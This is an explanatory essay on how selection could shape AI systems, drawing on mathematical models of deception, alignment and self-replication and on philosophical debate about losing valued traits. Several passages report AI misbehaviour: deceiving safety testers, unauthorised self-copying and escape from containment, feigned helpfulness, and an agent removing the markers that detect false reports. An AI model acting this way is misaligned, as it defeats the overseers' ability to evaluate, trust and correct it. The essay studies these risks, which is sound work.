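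Selection favoured the organisms that cheated Ofria's test because he judged them by their behaviour in one setting and let them reproduce in another. Nobody had programmed them to cheat, and they did not understand the test. Breeding systems without knowing what causes their behaviour is safer when the test closely resembles real use, but such a test is hard to design for an agent that will do many kinds of work for years.

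### Deception without a motive

The reply also warned that AI systems capable of deception could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire further abilities, including the ability to replicate. Boudry considers this a misuse of the word "deception". In biology, deception benefits the deceiver or its genes. A moth doesn't understand that the patterns on its wings are misleading, but the genes for those patterns spread because they fool predators. He argues that a language model in use doesn't benefit in this way, because the number of copies of it doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. It sometimes writes deceptive text because it learned from human writing that contains plenty of deception. When companies notice deceptive behaviour, they train their models to avoid it, which amounts to selecting against it.

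However, companies can only select against deception they notice. If one version of a model passed its safety tests partly by misleading the testers, the company would be more likely to release it and build later versions from it. Deception could then help a line of models persist, even though no single conversation affected the model's future. To show this had happened, researchers would need evidence that deceptive versions had replaced honest ones over several generations, which is roughly what Boudry asks for.

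*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a more general reason to doubt that current AI has selfish motives. Living things have to keep rebuilding themselves, and they die if they stop taking in food and energy. Natural selection has therefore given them preferences that help them survive, such as a dislike of bitter tastes, which often indicate poison. A language model doesn't maintain itself. If the electricity failed, it would stop, and it would do nothing to restore the supply. Its goals come from its users, and developers select it for usefulness.

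Heylighen therefore expects AI to be submissive rather than domineering. Submissiveness has its own dangers, since a chatbot that agrees with everything may encourage a user's delusions or suicidal thoughts. He also thinks that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, and that the main task is therefore to get them to apply those values well.

But a system can have traits that help it survive without having a drive to survive. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew the older GPT-4o from its chatbot. Many users missed GPT-4o's warm manner and protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. GPT-4o stayed available longer because people had become attached to it, much like the hard-to-remove AI that Hendrycks describes. OpenAI removed it again in February 2026, so the company still decided which models to keep, as a breeder does with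 animals.

Heylighen also warns against letting AI agents replicate. His reassurance depends on developers and users selecting systems for usefulness. Agents that copied themselves could instead be selected for survival, the process that he says gave animals their selfish drives.

### How close is independent evolution?

In April, Müller and his co-authors wrote that no known agent could fully self-replicate, according to The Brighter Side of News. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues wrote that AI systems had already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and had made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Both statements can be true, because to reproduce independently an agent must also obtain a computer, pay for it and keep the copy running.

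Tests have measured some of these steps separately. In 2025 Xudong Pan and colleagues reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they examined could copy themselves onto the machine they were running on. On RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, the best models that year could rent computers and write self-spreading programs, but struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running reliably. Models have become much more capable since then.

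Müller and colleagues say that the copying observed so far is not yet a result of evolution. Developers also reported containment failures in 2026, but an escaped system starts evolving only if it makes copies that differ and keep copying themselves.

In a later PNAS letter, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) suggest how to tell when that point is near. They want assessors to ask whether a system could "become a lineage" and to check five properties, all of which already exist to some degree.

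| Property | Current state |
|---|---|
| Creates new copies or instances without help | Achieved in tests, but reliable independence is harder |
| Passes on changes | Routine for prompts, memories, tools and weights |
| Generates variation | Developers do most of this, and agents increasingly rewrite their own software |
| Faces selection | Benchmarks, sales and user engagement all affect what spreads |
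| Can act on its surroundings | Many agents can use browsers and cloud computers, usually within limits |

A dangerous ecosystem would need all five at once, outside human control, but some recent systems combine several. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its instructions, skills and memory during a single run without anyone resetting it.

People are also handing over more of AI development. Estep reports that by May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software, up from a few per cent before February 2025. People could still decide which projects to pursue and which models to release, so this doesn't mean that Claude did 80 per cent of the research. But much of the variation now comes from AI. If AI also takes over more of the selection, adaptation may speed up, as *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*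 (2026) finds in a mathematical model.

That would also blur the distinction between breeding and wild evolution. An AI that chose its successors would be selecting deliberately, as a human breeder does, but people could not assume that its criteria still matched theirs. Boudry and Friederich's argument is strongest while people set the selection criteria and can check that the resulting systems meet them.

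The July exchange did not settle how soon any of this might become dangerous. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry replies that the principle has often caused harm by blocking useful technology, such as nuclear power and genetically modified crops, though he is open to an exception for catastrophic risks. Both sides still support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

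### Humans and AI as one organism

According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that humans and AI could eventually function as a single "evolutionary individual" instead of competing. They compare this to the merger of two microbes that produced the first complex cells. One microbe came to live inside the other, and its descendants are now mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food.

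Biologists call such events major evolutionary transitions. Rainey emphasises transitions that create a new unit of selection, a theme he had already developed in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*. The combined unit has to reproduce as a whole and vary in ways that its offspring inherit, so close cooperation alone isn't enough. People who rely on AI every day do not yet meet these conditions, because their children don't inherit a particular AI from them. They might if parents passed on personal assistants that had adapted to the family over several generations, and if the quality of the partnership affected how many children people had.

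Such a merger could prevent open conflict, since neither partner could reproduce without the other, but each could still lose traits it started with. The ancestors of mitochondria were free-living bacteria, probably with thousands of genes, but human mitochondria have only 37. Some of the other genes moved to the cell's nucleus, and many disappeared because the host made them unnecessary. Human abilities could decline for the same reason if an AI partner did the same work using fewer resources.

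### What obedience would not protect

The debate in Hendrycks, Boudry and the PNAS paper is about whether AI will become selfish and dangerous to people. Bostrom's scenarios don't require AI to be either. Consciousness and play could disappear even among obedient machines if people selected them for cheap and useful work.

Breeders can keep complete control of domestic animals and still remove some of their abilities. People have bred silk moths for silk for thousands of years, and the adult moths can no longer fly. Flight could disappear without breeders intending it, because moths that people housed and fed didn't need to fly. Developers who select AI for low prices and reliable work could similarly eliminate a tendency to play, or a capacity for experience if the AI had one, while the AI remained fully domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense.

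Unconscious machines would not need ambition to spread. Estep argues that the people who run AI systems already protect them from interference, improve them, and obtain more computers and energy for them, all of which theorists once expected a power-seeking AI to do for itself. These people act for their own reasons, but as a result AI gains resources and takes over more decisions. Unconscious machines could therefore take over much of the economy just because people kept buying the cheapest service.

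## What mathematical models of AI evolution show

Most of the debate about AI and natural selection has been verbal, but two papers from 2026 model parts of it mathematically. Harris models AI systems that design their own successors. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model AI systems that depend on people to repair them. Neither paper discusses play or happiness, but both work out the conditions under which a trait lasts, so we can ask whether the traits people value would meet them.

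### A tree of possible programs

Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible. Harris expects self-designed AI to be different, because a system could design a successor that has little in common with itself. He therefore models AI evolution as an endlessly branching tree. Each point on the tree is a complete program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design, each with some probability. In the model, evolution never returns to an earlier program. There are enough possible programs for this, since the number that would fit into one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, although nearly all of them would crash or do nothing.

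In this model, programs design their own successors, but people control the computers. A program's fitness is therefore the amount of computing power that people allocate to its descendants, perhaps based on test results or on talking to the system. This is a form of breeding in which people do all the selecting among variants designed entirely by AI.

Fitness can fall even if people always give more to better programs. If the tree has only one branch, each program can design only one successor. If each successor is also worse than the last, people have nothing better to choose, and fitness can fall to zero. The Price equation implies Fisher's guarantee that average fitness never falls, but only without mutation, and here every generation may be a very large mutation. Harris agrees that it would be odd for an AI to keep designing worse successors, but points out that a temporary drop in fitness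 might be a necessary step towards long-term success.

### When the fitter design has the worse lineage

Long-run success in the model depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent. If a program's lineage has size $Z(s)$ after $s$ generations, the exponent is

$$g=\lim_{s\to\infty} Z(s)^{1/s}$$

which is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation over a very long time. (For some lineages this average never settles down, and Harris then uses upper and lower limits.)

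The exponent can differ from immediate fitness. For example, suppose we start with one copy each of two designs. Design A has a fitness of 4, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. Design B has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2.

| Generation | Lineage of A | Lineage of B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 31% |
| 6 | 30 | 32 | 51% |
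| 11 | 231 | 1,024 | 82% |
| 21 | 13,301 | 1,048,576 | 99% |

A's lineage exponent is 1.5 and B's is 2, so B's lineage eventually overtakes A's despite A's early lead. This would be true even if half of B's descendants failed completely and the other half had a fitness of 4, because the average would still be 2 and the table would be the same. But B's lineage depends on people giving B some computing power at the start. If they had given it all to A because A performed better, B's fitness would have been zero and it would have had no descendants.

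Something like this happens in practice with coding agents that rewrite their own software. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent's test score was a poor predictor of how well its descendants would do. Earlier methods' score-based measures had correlations of 0.27 to 0.44 with long-run improvement, while a measure that pooled the scores of an agent's whole lineage reached 0.63 to 0.78. Choosing parents by the pooled measure produced better agents with less computing. By contrast, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a system that chooses parents mainly by their own scores, with some preference for those that have had few offspring.

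This is mildly good news for valued traits. In Harris's model, a heritable trait takes over if the lineages that have it grow faster in the long run than all others, even if it is a handicap at first. A design that used a tenth of its computing power on playful experiments could be like B if those experiments helped it design better successors.

However, a trait with the same exponent as its rivals can still disappear. Harris gives the example of a line whose fitness is one half, then two thirds, then three quarters and so on, while its rival's fitness is always 1. The handicap shrinks towards zero, and both lines have an exponent of 1. Yet after about 100 generations, the handicapped line is only a hundredth of its rival's size, and its share keeps falling towards zero. If the handicap had shrunk faster, from a quarter to a ninth to a sixteenth and so on, the line would have levelled off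 at half its rival's size. So even if engineers keep reducing a valued trait's handicap, the trait can still disappear if they do it too slowly.

### What locking adds

Harris shows that fitness rises to its highest reachable level if two conditions hold. First, there must be an upper limit to the fitness any program can reach. Second, every program must have at least some fixed probability, η (eta), of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and can only produce more copies of itself. Harris calls this second condition "η-locking".

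Suppose η is 10 per cent and the highest reachable fitness is 2. A locked copy of a program with a fitness of 1.95 multiplies by 1.95 each generation. An unlocked program can leave at most 2 successors, and at least a tenth of them are locked, so the unlocked population can multiply by at most 1.8. The locked copies of very fit programs therefore take over. Without locking, a population could find an excellent design and lose it because the design's successors were worse.

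(A weaker condition, under which each program merely has a probability η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, only puts a floor under long-run growth. Average fitness may go up and down for ever. And if there is no upper limit to fitness, even locking allows a large part of the population to consist of failures, because each spectacular new design can produce many useless successors.)

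Locking protects fitness, but it doesn't protect a design's other traits from competition. A locked copy of a playful mind would still be playful, because copying is perfect. But if its fitness were 1.9 and a joyless rival's were 2, it would have the same 5 per cent handicap as the trait in the earlier example, which fell from 99 to 1 per cent of the population in 179 generations.

Harris treats a program's usefulness to people, its "utility", separately from its fitness. If expected utility depends smoothly on fitness and both have upper and lower limits, then with locking the population's expected utility converges to that of the fittest reachable programs, which could be high or low. If a single bad program could do unlimited harm, the expected result could be catastrophic even when almost every program is close to maximum fitness.

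### Selecting for capability and deception

Harris models a case in which people judge an AI partly by how capable it is and partly by how capable it seems. Each program combines a capability with a deception strategy, and the two evolve independently. A program's fitness is the sum of what it gains from real capability and what it gains from deceiving the evaluators. Harris proves that, given locking and limited fitness, capability and deception both rise to their highest reachable levels.

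If capability can add up to 10 points to a program's score and deception up to 3, only a program with the maximum of both can reach the highest total of 13. A fully capable and honest program scores 10. The deceptive program multiplies 1.3 times as fast, so if the two lineages start out equal, the deceptive one is about 190 times as large after 20 generations.

The result assumes that deception does not reduce capability. If planning a deception used up computing power the program needed for its work, or if evaluators punished the deception they caught, an honest program might have the highest total. Harris suggests basing fitness on automatic, objective tests, which would remove the advantage of deceiving people. But programs could still exploit flaws in the tests, as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did when it removed the markers used to detect false reports.

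Eicher (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. His simulated models hold collections of beliefs, each with a test score and a true value, and models that score well have more descendants. He calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but is harmful. When score and value were unrelated, deceptive beliefs made up a quarter of the available beliefs but about 35 per cent of the final population. When score and value matched perfectly, no deceptive beliefs survived. Selecting more strongly for high scores made little difference to their final share. In more complex versions, deception fell substantially only when the evaluators improved, the tests changed in response to the models, and mutation supplied new beliefs.

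Harris's proof would work just as well if the second contribution were playfulness instead of deception, as long as people gave playful programs more computing power. But if people rewarded programs for seeming to enjoy themselves, selection would favour a convincing appearance of enjoyment, whether or not the program felt anything.

### Why helping people might pay

In Harris's model, people decide how much each program reproduces. Lo and Zhao instead ask whether AI would evolve to help people who controlled only part of its reproduction. Their answer depends on the fact that copies of the same AI can all fail at once.

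Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, use an example to show why a lineage, like an investor, can do better in the long run by diversifying. In 80 per cent of generations, only copies that do their assigned task reproduce, and in the other 20 per cent, only copies that follow a rule of conduct do. A single copy has the best chance of reproducing if it always does the task, but if every copy does that, the lineage dies out in the first generation in which only rule-following copies can reproduce. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80 per cent of its copies do the task and 20 per cent follow the rule, even though this lowers a copy's average chance of success from 80 to 68 per cent.

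In Lo and Zhao's model, an aligned AI uses a fraction of its resources to provide a service to people, while a self-directed AI uses all of its resources to copy itself. These terms describe behaviour, not motives. Occasionally, a failure of shared software, hardware or power hits every copy in a lineage, and any that are not restored are lost. The AI may be able to restore some copies itself, and people restore others, trying to favour those that have helped them.

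If people offer no other reward, a lineage's long-run growth rate per generation is

$$I(f)=p\ln\big[h_A+(1-s)h_H+f(2s-1)h_H\big]+(1-p)\ln\big[m(1-cf)\big]$$

where:

- $f$ is the share of the lineage's behaviour that is aligned.
- $p$ is the probability of a shared failure in one generation, which lasts from a few months to a year.
- $c$ is the fraction of its resources that an AI gives up by helping.
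- $s$ is how accurately people target their help. They restore an aligned AI with probability $s$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$, so 0.5 means that they don't discriminate at all.
- $h_H$ is how many copies people's help adds for each AI they restore, and $h_A$ is how many the AI can restore by itself.
- $m$ is the number of copies that a self-directed AI leaves in a normal generation.

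The first term is growth after a failure, which alignment increases, and the second is growth in normal times, which alignment reduces. Evolution favours some alignment only if a small step away from $f=0$ gains more in the first term than it loses in the second. The gain is $p(2s-1)h_H/[h_A+(1-s)h_H]$ and the loss is $(1-p)c$. Requiring the gain to be larger gives an upper limit on the AI's ability to restore itself:

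$$\frac{h_A}{h_H}<\frac{p(2s-1)}{(1-p)c}-(1-s)$$

Rearranging the same inequality gives the minimum accuracy with which people must target their help:

$$s>\frac{(1-p)c\,(1+h_A/h_H)+p}{(1-p)c+2p}$$

Suppose a shared failure happens in 2 per cent of generations and helping uses 10 per cent of an AI's resources. If the AI can't restore itself at all, people must be right at least 86 per cent of the time. If people are always right, alignment disappears once the AI's capacity to restore itself reaches about 20 per cent of theirs. The table shows how much aligned behaviour evolution favours in other cases.

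| People's accuracy | AI's own capacity, relative to people's | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 95% | 5% | 9% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 95% | 15% | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |

Even in the best case, only a fifth of behaviour is aligned, because helping uses resources all the time but failures are rare. Rewarding help in normal times works much better. Evolution favours full alignment if $(2s-1)B$ is at least $c$, where $s$ is accuracy and $B$ is the reward as a fraction of normal output. With 95 per cent accuracy, a reward of about 11 per cent would be enough.

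### How the conditions can disappear

Both conditions can fail as AI evolves. An AI lineage could invest in its own backups and repairs instead of earning help from people. Lo and Zhao find that once this investment gives more protection per unit of resources than alignment does, evolution switches to it completely. A mixture of the two is stable only when they give exactly equal protection per unit.

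Alignment can also disappear without any new technology if a growing number of AIs share a fixed amount of human help. In the example, with 95 per cent accuracy, this happens when the AIs' capacity to restore themselves reaches about 13 per cent of what people offer each of them. If that capacity started at 1 per cent, a thirteenfold increase in the number of AIs would be enough. The loss is permanent if self-directed AI can keep growing without people. Otherwise, failures will reduce the AI population again, and alignment may return.

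The other weak point is that people have to find out which AIs are helpful and direct resources to them. This takes effort, but everyone benefits from living among helpful AIs, including those who never check, so it resembles what economists call a public good. In the model, some people target their help and others restore AIs at random. If both groups benefit equally from alignment, the group that targets its help grows more slowly because only its members make this effort. Eventually that group disappears, along with the alignment it supported.

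If people who target get an extra private benefit, targeting can survive, but only if enough people do it at the start. In the example, even if those who target never make a mistake, 71 per cent of people must target before evolution favours any alignment. Lo and Zhao treat targeting as a trait that people inherit, so it would disappear very slowly. But careful checks could disappear among companies within a few years if those that paid for them lost business to those that didn't.

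People trying to punish self-directed AIs will sometimes punish helpful ones by mistake. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, people misjudge 10 per cent of AIs, helping uses 10 per cent of an AI's resources, pretending to help uses 15 per cent, and escaping control uses 20 per cent. Helpful AIs do best only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of an AI's offspring. If the penalty is smaller, openly self-directed AIs do best. If it is larger, pretenders do best, because in this model they are never punished, while honest helpers sometimes are.

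Alignment that depends on such penalties may not last once they end. If people no longer favour helpful AIs, helping uses 5 per cent of resources, and AI goes through 50 generations in one human generation, the ratio of aligned to self-directed AIs falls by about 92 per cent in that time.

### Too little alignment to survive on

Some alignment may persist and still not be enough for people. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity helps the human population to grow, that self-directed activity harms it, and that both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If there is no limit to this influence, the aligned share must exceed

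$$f_{\text{req}}=\frac{\beta_-}{\beta_++\beta_-}$$

where $\beta_+$ is the benefit of a unit of aligned activity and $\beta_-$ is the harm done by a unit of self-directed activity. If the two are equal, at least half of all AI activity must be aligned. In the worked example, evolution favours 20 per cent at most, which is enough only if self-directed activity does less than a quarter as much harm as aligned activity does good. Below the required share, the human population eventually falls towards zero, provided that AI can outgrow it without human help.

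In this model, an AI population that depended entirely on people for repairs could not eliminate them. As the number of people fell, each failure would destroy more of the AI, giving the human population a chance to recover.

Lo and Zhao tested how demanding the requirement is by trying 400,000 combinations of parameters for AI that can't restore itself. Only 2.4 per cent produced enough alignment. Adding a reward of 20 per cent of normal output raised this to 36 per cent. The parameter ranges were only illustrative and nobody knows the real values, so these figures are not probabilities. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that self-directed AI is harmful. If it ignored people and left their resources alone, any amount of alignment would be enough.

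### Replacing alignment with play

The same equations apply to any heritable behaviour that uses resources, so we can replace alignment with play. Suppose play reduces a mind's output by 10 per cent and does nothing to help it reproduce. A patron, who might be a person, a government or another AI, wants play to continue and rewards the minds it believes are playful. For simplicity, we assume that there are no shared failures and that a mind that doesn't play and gets no reward exactly replaces itself.

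| Reward, as a share of output | Patron's accuracy | Growth factor, playful | Growth factor, not playful | What happens to play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.90 | 1.00 | Disappears |
| 8% | 100% | 0.98 | 1.00 | Disappears |
| 15% | 80% | 1.02 | 1.03 | Disappears slowly |
| 15% | 95% | 1.04 | 1.01 | Takes over |
| 100% | 50% | 1.40 | 1.50 | Disappears |

Without a patron, play falls from 99 to 1 per cent of the population in about 87 generations. It persists only if a patron can recognise it and has enough resources to offset its disadvantage. In the third row, playful minds increase in number while their share of the population shrinks, so the patron might think the policy is working. In the last row, the patron is extremely generous but can't tell who is playing, so the money makes no difference.

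That last row could describe consciousness. If consciousness uses extra resources and nobody can tell which minds have it, no reward, however large, can preserve it. Play is easier to observe, but a mind that used 3 per cent of its output to imitate play would do better than one that used 10 per cent to really play.

Playful minds could not solve the problem by giving each other resources, since whatever one received another would lose. The resources have to come from a patron outside the group, who is in the same position as the people who check whether AI is helpful. If supporting play brings the patron no advantage, competitors that don't support it will grow faster, and eventually there may be no patron left. All this assumes that play makes a mind less productive overall. If play made the rest of a mind's work more than about 11 per cent more productive, that would make up for the tenth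 lost to play, and no patron would be needed.

Experience might slow the loss of play. Brennan and colleagues study an AI that keeps a count of what its environment has rewarded and adjusts its behaviour to match. If it had been rewarded for play on 80 of 100 occasions, its inclination to play would fall to 50% after another 60 occasions that rewarded only work. If it had been rewarded for play on 800 of 1,000 occasions, the same fall would take 600. A longer history of play therefore delays the loss but doesn't prevent it, and an AI with a limited memory would lose the habit sooner.

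Faster improvement would not help if the evaluators had overlooked play. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* proves that when an AI improves itself towards a mistaken target, testing more variants only gets it there sooner, while its measured performance keeps rising. In that model, natural selection can eventually correct the mistake, but only towards the behaviour that is best for growth, because lineages with that behaviour outgrow the others. If play reduced growth, natural selection would work against it too.

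### What the models leave out

Harris's programs do not communicate, form coalitions or change their designs in response to other programs. They also can't combine parts of different programs, which seriously limits what the model can show about Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, in which minds replace their parts with modules from elsewhere. In Harris's tree, a valued trait stays with the design that has it and spreads or declines with that design's lineage. If AIs could exchange parts, engineers might move a love of play into a fitter design, or they might remove it and keep everything else.

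Lo and Zhao assume that copies in the same lineage choose their actions independently, which allows a lineage to be partly aligned. Copies of one mind might well all make the same choice. In that case a lineage does best by being either fully aligned or not aligned at all, and the conditions for alignment to persist become much stricter. In the worked example with perfect targeting, alignment would disappear once the AI's own capacity for repairs reached about 0.6 per cent of people's, instead of 20 per cent.

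Their AIs don't plan, either. An AI that understood how it was being selected might pretend to be helpful until it no longer needed repairs. It might also agree with others to protect something they all valued, which evolution can't do. The human side of the model is also simple, with two inherited types of people and no governments or companies. Lo and Zhao mostly assume that AI reaches its best strategy at once, although their simulations suggest that this could take 12 to 45 human generations.

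Neither model has a variable for consciousness, or for whether an AI's life is good for it. Harris's "utility" is usefulness to people, and Lo and Zhao measure the human outcome by population size. A future in which AI served a growing human population perfectly would count as a success in both models, even if the people and the AIs had stopped enjoying anything.

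## When is a change in values a loss?

Calling that joyless future a failure is a value judgement, which cannot be derived from a model of evolution. We may be able to use biology and economics to predict which traits are likely to disappear, but people who agree on the prediction can still disagree about whether the disappearance would matter.

### Fitter is not better

Bostrom argues that fitness does not imply worth. If it did, we would have to call a plague that killed every mammal an improvement, since the germs would have proved fitter. His scenarios would also be harmless, because the fitness-maximisers would deserve the world's resources more. He thinks few people would openly say that the fitter deserve more, but he suspects that similar thoughts survive in a general deference to the natural order, or in the idea that might makes right.

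Fitness also depends on laws and taxes, so a society partly decides which types are fit. Suppose playful minds leave slightly fewer copies than joyless ones. Then a government subsidises play, and they leave slightly more. If fitness implied worth, the subsidy would have made playful minds worthier than joyless ones, even though neither kind lived any differently.

### Two ways to be outcompeted

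Eudaemonic agents could die out, or they could survive indefinitely while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero. Bostrom counts both outcomes as disasters, the second because the lost resources could have supported worthwhile lives.

Suppose the eudaemonic agents own 100 units of resources, and another million units are unclaimed.

| Outcome | Units held by eudaemonic agents | Share of claimed resources |
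|---|---|---|
| They die out | 0 | 0% |
| They keep their holdings, and competitors take the rest | 100 | 0.01% |
| Competitors take nearly all the rest, but trade makes the eudaemonic agents ten times richer | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| There are no competitors, and they eventually settle half of what is unclaimed | 500,100 | 100% |

If every unit supports the same amount of worthwhile life, and unrealised value counts in full, we should compare each outcome with the last row. Extinction then loses 500,100 units and survival on the original holdings loses 500,000, so surviving this way is 99.98 per cent as bad as extinction.

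Compared with the present, however, the agents in the second row have lost nothing. They have the same homes, friends and games as before, and the missing lives would have belonged to people who never existed. Someone who thinks that not creating a happy person harms nobody has no reason to call this outcome a disaster. That person could still object if the competitors stole the agents' property or were conscious and miserable.

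The third row shows that a falling share can accompany a real gain. Bostrom accepts this, and gives the example of unconscious robots that own property but make everyone else richer. He wants to maximise the total resources that eudaemonic agents hold, or at least to stop that total from reaching zero. The second row almost completely fails to maximise the total, but it does keep the total above zero.

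### Removing the constraints

In *Technology will destroy human nature*, the writer Kaj Sotala argues that humans occupy a small region in the space of possible minds because constraints keep them there. For example, people can't copy themselves, join their brains together or rewrite their desires. Technology may remove these constraints one by one, and people could then lose the storytelling, friendship and individuality that developed under them.

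Some of these changes could start without a competitor. Sotala imagines someone who edits their brain on a bad day to feel slightly better all the time. After that, permanent bliss seems less strange, so they edit it again. Others might connect their brains so closely that they shared thoughts and memories and were no longer separate people. Sotala thinks that a mind released from one constraint might still be recognisably human, but that one released from enough of them would resemble Spiegelman's stripped-down RNA. He doubts that any world order could prevent this, and expects humanity to vanish eventually.

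The argument that human nature won't last leaves open how much of it we should miss. Sotala lists things that anthropologists have found in cultures everywhere, including music, jokes, empathy and hospitality. The list also includes childhood fears, the manipulation of social relations, and envy, which few people would miss. He acknowledges that people will disagree about which items are worth keeping, and one of his readers asked why we should privilege the present at all.

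### Many values, easily lost

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, is more confident that such a future would be worse. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless its goals inherit human values in detail. In his view, human values have many parts, and losing even one can ruin the result.

A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that cared about the feeling of discovery or friendship, but not about real discoveries or friends, might live in a permanent illusion. A mind that cared about real discoveries but not about experience might keep making them with nobody there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky is not sure this is possible.

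Boredom makes animals look for better options, but Yudkowsky argues that it might not survive competition, because an efficient mind needs only limited exploration. If such a mind had a million days ahead of it and could try everything available in a thousand, it could spend the other 99.9 per cent of its time repeating whatever worked best. If the best option could change, it would have to keep exploring, but it would be looking for useful information and would have no reason to read a new novel just because it was new.

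Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings, even if they didn't have human bodies or tastes and he couldn't understand their pleasures. But he doesn't expect such a galaxy to appear unless someone who wants it has the power to bring it about.

It is less clear how many human values such a civilisation would need. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important, and suggests that we might want to befriend aliens who had evolved only these. That is a much lower standard than inheriting human values in detail, though he calls making any such list a fool's errand. *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, returns to the stricter view that AIs valuing happiness would not be enough, because people also care about many other things.

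In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out a difficulty with this view. If small differences in values can ruin the future, differences between people should worry us too. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with perfect experiences in a simulation, and by Yudkowsky's standard their ideal futures are nearly worthless.

Two people's values can agree in ordinary life and conflict only when someone pursues them to the limit. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both would probably support the same hospital, but given unlimited power, a classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian might prefer it empty. Carlsmith still thinks many people would produce a reasonably good future.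 If value were too fragile for that, each of us would have to fear everyone else, and even our own future self after a book had changed our mind. He also thinks that if differences between humans turn out to be tolerable, some differences between humans and AIs might be too.

Yudkowsky worried about a single mind that pursues its goal to the extreme. An evolving population need not contain such a mind, but strong selection could have a similar effect if what increases fitness diverged from what people value. If competition were milder, values only roughly like ours might still produce much that we would recognise as worthwhile.

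### Descendants have always been different

Hanson thinks people who want their descendants to share their values are asking for something no earlier generation received. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues that human cultures are very flexible and have changed about as fast as technology and the economy. He expects the pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At 50 times the present rate, 20 years would bring as much change as 1,000 years do now. Our descendants could therefore have alien values within our lifetimes, even if nobody built AI.

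He goes further in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), calling AIs "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever codes for a lineage's behaviour, which in humans is now mostly culture. People are giving AIs a tendency to express and value laughter, love, art, law and liberty, and he expects AIs to pass this on to the better AIs they build.

He compares fearing AI to refusing to let anyone leave Earth because people in space might one day outnumber those at home. He argues that it might make sense to take sides once both groups existed, but until then people in space are just one kind of descendant we might have.

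Hanson says that fighting our descendants because they are strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake", since natural selection favours creatures that favour their offspring. By itself, this repeats the inference from fitness to worth. His better argument is that we should be consistent. If we would accept great-grandchildren with strange values, we need a reason to reject machines with the same values. But we could also be consistent by worrying about both. In his later writing on cultural drift, Hanson shows some concern about where human values are heading.

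Hanson's forecast that AIs will keep laughter and love is also doubtful. Inheritance explains why early AIs might have them, but later generations could lose them if those traits reduced fitness. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will probably value having more descendants directly and abstractly. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. Descendants with that value would presumably laugh only if it helped them have more descendants.

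In a conversation with Hanson that Lantz published in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the AI researcher Katja Grace suggested a way to separate harmless changes from serious ones. She wouldn't mind enjoying different foods, but she would mind no longer caring whether she enjoyed her food. When Hanson asked which changes worried her, she mentioned AIs that just want to make a profit. He replied that people already want profit. But people also want other things, and she was worried about losing those.

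### Worthy successors

Some AI researchers welcome the prospect of AIs or augmented humans succeeding us. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn by trial and error, argued in an interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), that this succession is inevitable. He reasoned that no government or organisation represents a single human point of view, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

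This is a prediction about who will have power, and Sutton accepts that the outcome could be good or bad. He is optimistic for separate reasons. He thinks the rise of designed minds is a step in the history of the universe comparable to the formation of stars, planets and life. He also considers the present state of humanity "pretty bad", which makes him open to change, and he says we can choose to regard AIs as offspring and be proud of them.

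Patel answered that kinship isn't enough. Nazis were human, but if we expected the next generation to be Nazis, we would be very worried about handing them power. He added that a Russian unhappy with the tsar still had good reason to ask what kind of revolution was coming. Good parents don't plan their children's careers, but they do try to make them honest and unwilling to do harm, and he would treat AIs the same way.

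Sutton doubted that everyone could agree on universal values, but he wanted any change to be voluntary. That condition would rule out conquest but not Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, in which each upload willingly buys each module.

Other defenders of succession approve of it only if the successors have certain qualities. Daniel Faggella, who calls for a "worthy successor", thinks human happiness and love are slight compared with what other minds might achieve. It is hard to specify that achievement without relying on values we already have. Capability is a poor standard, since a very capable system may pursue something pointless. Complexity is no better, because by one common mathematical measure a random string of letters is more complex than any novel of the same length.

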